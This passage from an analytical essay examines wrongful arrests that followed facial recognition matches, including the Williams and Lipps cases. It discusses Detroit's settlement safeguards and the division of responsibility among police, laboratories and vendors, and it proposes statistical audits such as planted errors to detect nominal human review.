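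Specialist face examiners do much better than untrained people, so one could fairly object that Green's claim that people cannot oversee software is too general. This objection doesn't undermine the proposal, since an agency with good examiners could show that they perform well and go ahead.

A more serious reply is that an accused person may be owed an explanation however accurate the program is, and testing whether reviewers correct errors does not address that. But the second flaw Green identifies still applies if a court decides that nobody needs to examine the program because a human reviewer is involved. Afroze describes this in *United States v. Miller* (2021), where the court treated a face match as a lead that a detective had "confirmed". The court therefore did not give the match the scrutiny that expert evidence receives, even though the detective made the identification after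 the program did and was probably influenced by it.

Green's burden of proof could also set a higher standard for automated systems than for the methods they replace. Police can rely on an eyewitness without first showing that their eyewitnesses are accurate, so a force that failed Green's test might go back to a worse method. The evidence an agency submits should compare the program and its reviewers with whatever they would replace.

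### Wrongful arrests after human review

At least five people handled the face match that led to Robert Williams's arrest. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, which represented him, Detroit police took a blurry still from a shop's video of a 2018 theft and sent it to the Michigan State Police, who ran the face recognition search. A detective put Williams in a photo lineup, a second detective showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that police had already told the contractor that the lead came from face recognition, and that the contractor looked at a still from the video while choosing from the lineup.

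The steps did not independently check one another because they all depended on the same poor recording. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have helped more than looking at the picture again. The magistrate could have asked, but the ACLU says the detective's warrant request omitted the facts that made the match and the lineup unreliable. Williams spent 30 hours in a cell. He sued the detective, the police chief and the city, and the city paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

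Detroit police had made a similar mistake a few months before they arrested Williams. In July 2019 they stopped Michael Oliver on his way to work and jailed him for more than two days over a stolen phone. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a detective had searched with a distorted still that did not clearly show the thief's face. Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, which the ACLU lists among the visible differences police overlooked in such cases. He too sued the detective and the city.

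The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved its first face-search policy in 2019, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Analysts had to verify each match, a supervisor had to approve it, and police could not arrest anyone based on a match alone. In February 2023, with those rules in force, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Public approval of the kind Green wants did not prevent the arrest. The rules relied on analysts and supervisors to catch errors, and Green's first stage would have required the department to show that they could.

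In Florence, Kentucky, department policy likewise allowed face matches only as leads. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued, accusing the detective of failing to verify his identity. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

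#### Angela Lipps

The longest of these detentions began in July 2025, when officers arrested Angela Lipps outside her home in Tennessee. She was wanted for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarizes her complaint. A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks. An investigator in West Fargo, a separate city with its own police, ran the card's photograph through a face-search program, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media.

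Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures, but it had not. The search could at best suggest whose face was on the card. As Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the person carrying a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. The program may therefore have made no mistake. An examiner who compared Lipps with the card might have approved the match, and only a comparison with the surveillance pictures would have revealed the problem. According to her complaint, she and the woman in those pictures differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

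West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but charged nobody in their own case because they lacked enough evidence. The complaint alleges that in Fargo, Detective Lucas Heck requested a warrant without investigating thoroughly. FindLaw notes that prosecutors then filed for the warrant and a judge approved it. Lipps stayed in jail until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the case after seeing bank records that placed her in Tennessee. The false match explains only part of the delay. FindLaw attributes another part to her challenge to extradition, and her complaint mentions alleged probation violations in Tennessee.

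Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, Zibolski apologized for mistakes in the investigation, but not to Lipps, because the case was still open. He told KFGO (2026), a local radio station, that there might be no discipline because he had found no malice and suspected "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight. Lipps sued Heck and the city for $10 million in September. By 2 December, the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

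Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after the apology, requires a supervisor to review a case before any search and again before it goes to a prosecutor. Officers should submit all the pictures from an incident, record which agency ran the search, and list the other evidence of identity. They may no longer use other police departments' searches. These rules would probably have exposed the mistake about the card. However, they don't require the most important check, which was comparing the candidate with the person in the surveillance pictures.

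There are probably other cases. The ACLU knows of at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes another lawsuit, from June 2026. An innocent person who pleads guilty, or whose case prosecutors drop without explanation, may never learn that police ran a search.

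### What Detroit agreed to change

The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the Williams settlement as an attachment. The city did not admit liability, but it accepted four years of court enforcement, until June 2028, during which it may not weaken the new protections.

Two examiners and a supervisor must now approve a lead before a detective receives it. The detective then needs independent, reliable evidence before arranging a photo lineup. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view the lineup, and nobody may tell that witness about the face search. The officer who runs the lineup must not know which photograph is the suspect's. An arrest requires evidence besides the lead and the lineup, as well as written approval from two commanding officers.

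Any request for a warrant must include a report on the search. The report must show the original picture and any edits to it, describe faults such as poor light, and warn that a result is always false if the culprit is not in the database. It must also list the dates of other photographs of the same candidate. These dates would have been useful in Williams's case, because the search matched an expired license photograph although he had a newer one. If the newer photograph was in the database and the program ranked it much lower, a magistrate would have had a reason to doubt the match.

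Detroit police ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and the department credits the stricter rules for the fall. Only one of the nine produced a lead, compared with 60% of 115 requests in 2020. If the true rate were still 60%, nine searches would produce at most one lead only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The examiners may have become stricter, or the pictures may have been worse.

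Detroit's police department must give the police board weekly reports on its facial recognition searches, the crimes involved and the number of leads, but it does not have to report how often a second examiner disagreed with the first. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. A legal settlement also required it to audit arrests that followed facial recognition searches between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The department says it has finished the audit, but it could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

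### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators even though a control room light had misled them. The light led them to think that a stuck-open valve had closed, because it showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

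The detectives in the face-search cases resemble those operators only in part. Heck did not run the search, and he may not have been trained to ask which picture West Fargo had used. But he did not need to understand the software to compare Lipps with the surveillance pictures or find out whether she had been in North Dakota. A detective who asks for a warrant has real control over that request, so it seems fair to hold him responsible for what he left out, but not for the department's training.

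American law makes it harder to divide responsibility this way. A city is liable when its officers violate someone's rights only if the injured person shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. Judges are immune from such claims, and so are prosecutors for most charging decisions. The officer who requested the warrant is often the easiest person to sue, even when several others approved it. Neither Williams nor Lipps sued the company that made the software.

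A rule that only names a responsible person can therefore make a crumple zone worse. Under a rule that says "an examiner shall approve each match", a lawyer or a police chief can blame the examiner, and no one else has to explain the shortage of time or the untested program. But removing the name would probably leave the accused with nobody to question and make it harder to find out who searched with which picture, and it would not shift the blame to the vendor.

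Detroit's form has spaces for five signatures, from the examiner, a peer reviewer, a supervisor and two commanding officers, which makes it harder to blame only the detective. But the five signatures could still amount to one review if each person relies on the others. The commanders tick "approved" or "denied" without having to state what they checked. On a better form, each signer would answer a different question, such as whether the faces match, whether the picture was good enough to search with, or what evidence besides the search links this person to the crime.

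The penalty also affects whether examiners report errors. Detroit treats any violation of its face-search policy as major misconduct, with dismissal as the stated remedy. That may deter careless searches, but it also gives an examiner who notices a past mistake a strong reason not to report it. A force could reserve dismissal for concealment and deliberate misuse, and treat self-reported errors more leniently.

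### Duties of laboratories, police forces and vendors

Laboratories have the most developed duties of the three. An accredited laboratory must validate its methods and have competent people authorize its results. If it finds defective work, it must tell the customer and recall the work where necessary. The customer is usually the police, though, so the accused may not hear about the defect unless the police or prosecutor passes it on.

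A police force's duties depend much more on where it is. Detroit's duties come from a settlement, while Fargo's come from a policy that the chief can rewrite. Police control the steps between a search result and an arrest, so they are best placed to require other evidence and to tell prosecutors about the search.

Vendors know the most about the software but often have the fewest obligations to the accused. The AI Act will change this in the EU once its high-risk rules apply. Afroze explains that a provider must allow for human oversight and logs, manage known and foreseeable risks, examine its training and test data for bias, and keep technical documentation up to date. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. Police forces must also monitor performance and report serious incidents to both the provider and the regulator.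 Afroze contrasts this with American courts, which examine a program only if someone challenges it in a particular case.

Because a fine paid to a regulator does not help a defendant, Afroze proposes that courts attach consequences to missing safeguards. Without the technical documentation, a judge would presume the evidence inadmissible. Missing logs would count as a break in the chain of custody, the record of who handled a piece of evidence. If the human oversight was deficient, the system's output could not be the main basis for a conclusion. These proposals are not current law, but they would give prosecutors a reason to ask for the records before buying or using a system.

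When something goes wrong, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented that particular failure:

| Failure | Who should answer first | Who else may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The program had a fault that its maker knew about | Vendor | The laboratory or force, if it ignored a warning |
| Nobody had tested the program on material this poor | Whoever put it into use | Vendor, if it advertised the program for such material |
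| Someone searched with the wrong picture | Whoever submitted it | The force that acted on the result without asking |
| An examiner approved a match without comparing the faces | Examiner | Managers, if they allowed too little time |
| Police had no evidence besides the match | Detective and supervisor | The force, if it gave no training |
| The warrant request left out the search or its weaknesses | Detective | Prosecutor, if aware of the omission |

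A wrongly accused person should not have to work out which row applies before receiving compensation. The force that made the arrest could pay first and then recover a share from the laboratory or vendor, and it can write this into its purchase contract.

### Detecting nominal review

Most wrongful arrests come to light slowly. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, and Fargo's chief didn't learn which picture West Fargo had used in its search until three months after her release. An audit should find poor review before it harms anyone. The Horizon prosecutions, in which people kept vouching for a faulty system, suggest that an audit should not depend on reviewers' assurances.

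#### Override rates

The simplest measure is how often reviewers reject the software's answer. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is suspicious, but a low rate can mean either that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely check it carefully. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer catches 80% of wrong matches, and the hurried one checks only a random tenth of matches that carefully. If the careful reviewer's program is wrong 1% of the time, the hurried reviewer's program is wrong 10% of the time, and neither reviewer ever rejects a correct match, then both reject 0.8% of matches.

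| | Hurried reviewer, poor software | Careful reviewer, good software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches among 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Matches rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong matches accepted | 92 | 2 |
| Expected catches among 50 planted errors | 4 | 40 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, although one lets through 46 times as many wrong matches as the other. A high rate doesn't prove that review is good either, because a reviewer can reject correct answers. Green also warns about the limits of counting overrides. Override rates are more useful for detecting changes, such as when a reviewer's rate falls by half after a new manager sets a daily target.

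#### Time per case

Software can record how long a reviewer keeps the images open. A very short time can prove that no review happened, though a long time can't prove that one did. Auditors should look at the whole spread of times, not only the average. If a hurried reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of 100 matches and five seconds on each of the other 900, the average is a little over a minute, which might pass for quick but honest work. The median is five seconds, which is too short to compare two fingerprints.

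#### Blind and informed reviewers

Another method is to have a second examiner judge a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose that a laboratory does this for 200 matches that the program proposed:

| | Blind examiner accepts | Blind examiner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Informed reviewer accepts | 168 | 27 |
| Informed reviewer rejects | 2 | 3 |

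The two examiners agree in 171 of 200 cases, or 85.5%. If seeing the program's answer made no difference and the examiners were equally strict, the 29 disagreements should split about evenly. But in 27 of them, the examiner who had seen the program's answer sided with it, and chance would almost never produce so uneven a split.

This shows that the program's answer influenced the reviewer, but the influence may have made the reviewer more accurate. If the program is more accurate than the examiners, most of the 27 matches could be correct. The laboratory has to investigate them, ideally with evidence from outside the comparison, such as proof that the person was elsewhere. Rotating examiners between the two roles would also rule out the possibility that the blind examiner is just stricter.

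#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to slip cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

With 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer should catch about 40 (50 × 0.8). The hurried reviewer looks at about five of them and should catch about four (50 × 0.1 × 0.8). The counts will vary by chance, but in roughly 19 tests out of 20 the careful reviewer would catch between 34 and 45, and the hurried one between 1 and 8. These ranges don't overlap, and neither depends on how often the software is wrong in real cases.

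Even 10 planted errors would usually be enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but they would give only a rough estimate of each one's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%.

Planted errors have to be as hard to catch as real ones. For a face search, an auditor could remove all photographs of a known person from a copy of the database, then search the copy with a picture of that person. Every candidate would be wrong, and the top one would be the kind of lookalike the program produces in real searches. For DNA, the laboratory can mix samples from four volunteers and give the analyst a draft result that assumes three contributors. In a machine-drafted report, the auditor can change one detail so that the recording contradicts it.

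The auditor should also plant correct matches, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Reviewers should know that the laboratory runs such tests but not which cases are tests. Spreading the errors over several months helps, because reviewers may become more alert if mistakes suddenly become common. Someone outside the review team must keep the list of planted cases and remove each one before it leaves the laboratory, so that no detective receives a volunteer's name as a suspect.

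Planted comparisons would not have exposed the mistake in the Lipps case, because Fargo's detectives were wrong about which picture West Fargo had used. To test for that kind of mistake, an auditor would have to plant a faulty file, such as one with a picture from the wrong source, and see whether the detective or supervisor asked about it before requesting a warrant. The exercise should end well before anything reaches a real court.

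Planted errors are harder to use in forces that run few searches. Detroit ran nine searches in 2025, so 50 planted errors would have outnumbered the real cases by more than five to one. A state police unit that searches for many departments could run the tests for all of them, or examiners from several forces could take the same test. A monthly audit like Fargo's, which must include case outcomes, is a reasonable addition for forces with few searches, though the outcome may not be known until someone has spent months in jail.

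A laboratory should decide before the first test how it will respond to a bad result. If a reviewer catches only 4 of 50 errors, retraining the reviewer won't help the people affected by matches that reviewer has already approved. The laboratory should have someone else repeat those comparisons, starting with cases in which a person is in custody, and tell prosecutors and defense lawyers why. It should also check how much time it gave the reviewer. If everyone in the unit catches about 4 errors, the cause is probably the workload, and the director should be held responsible.
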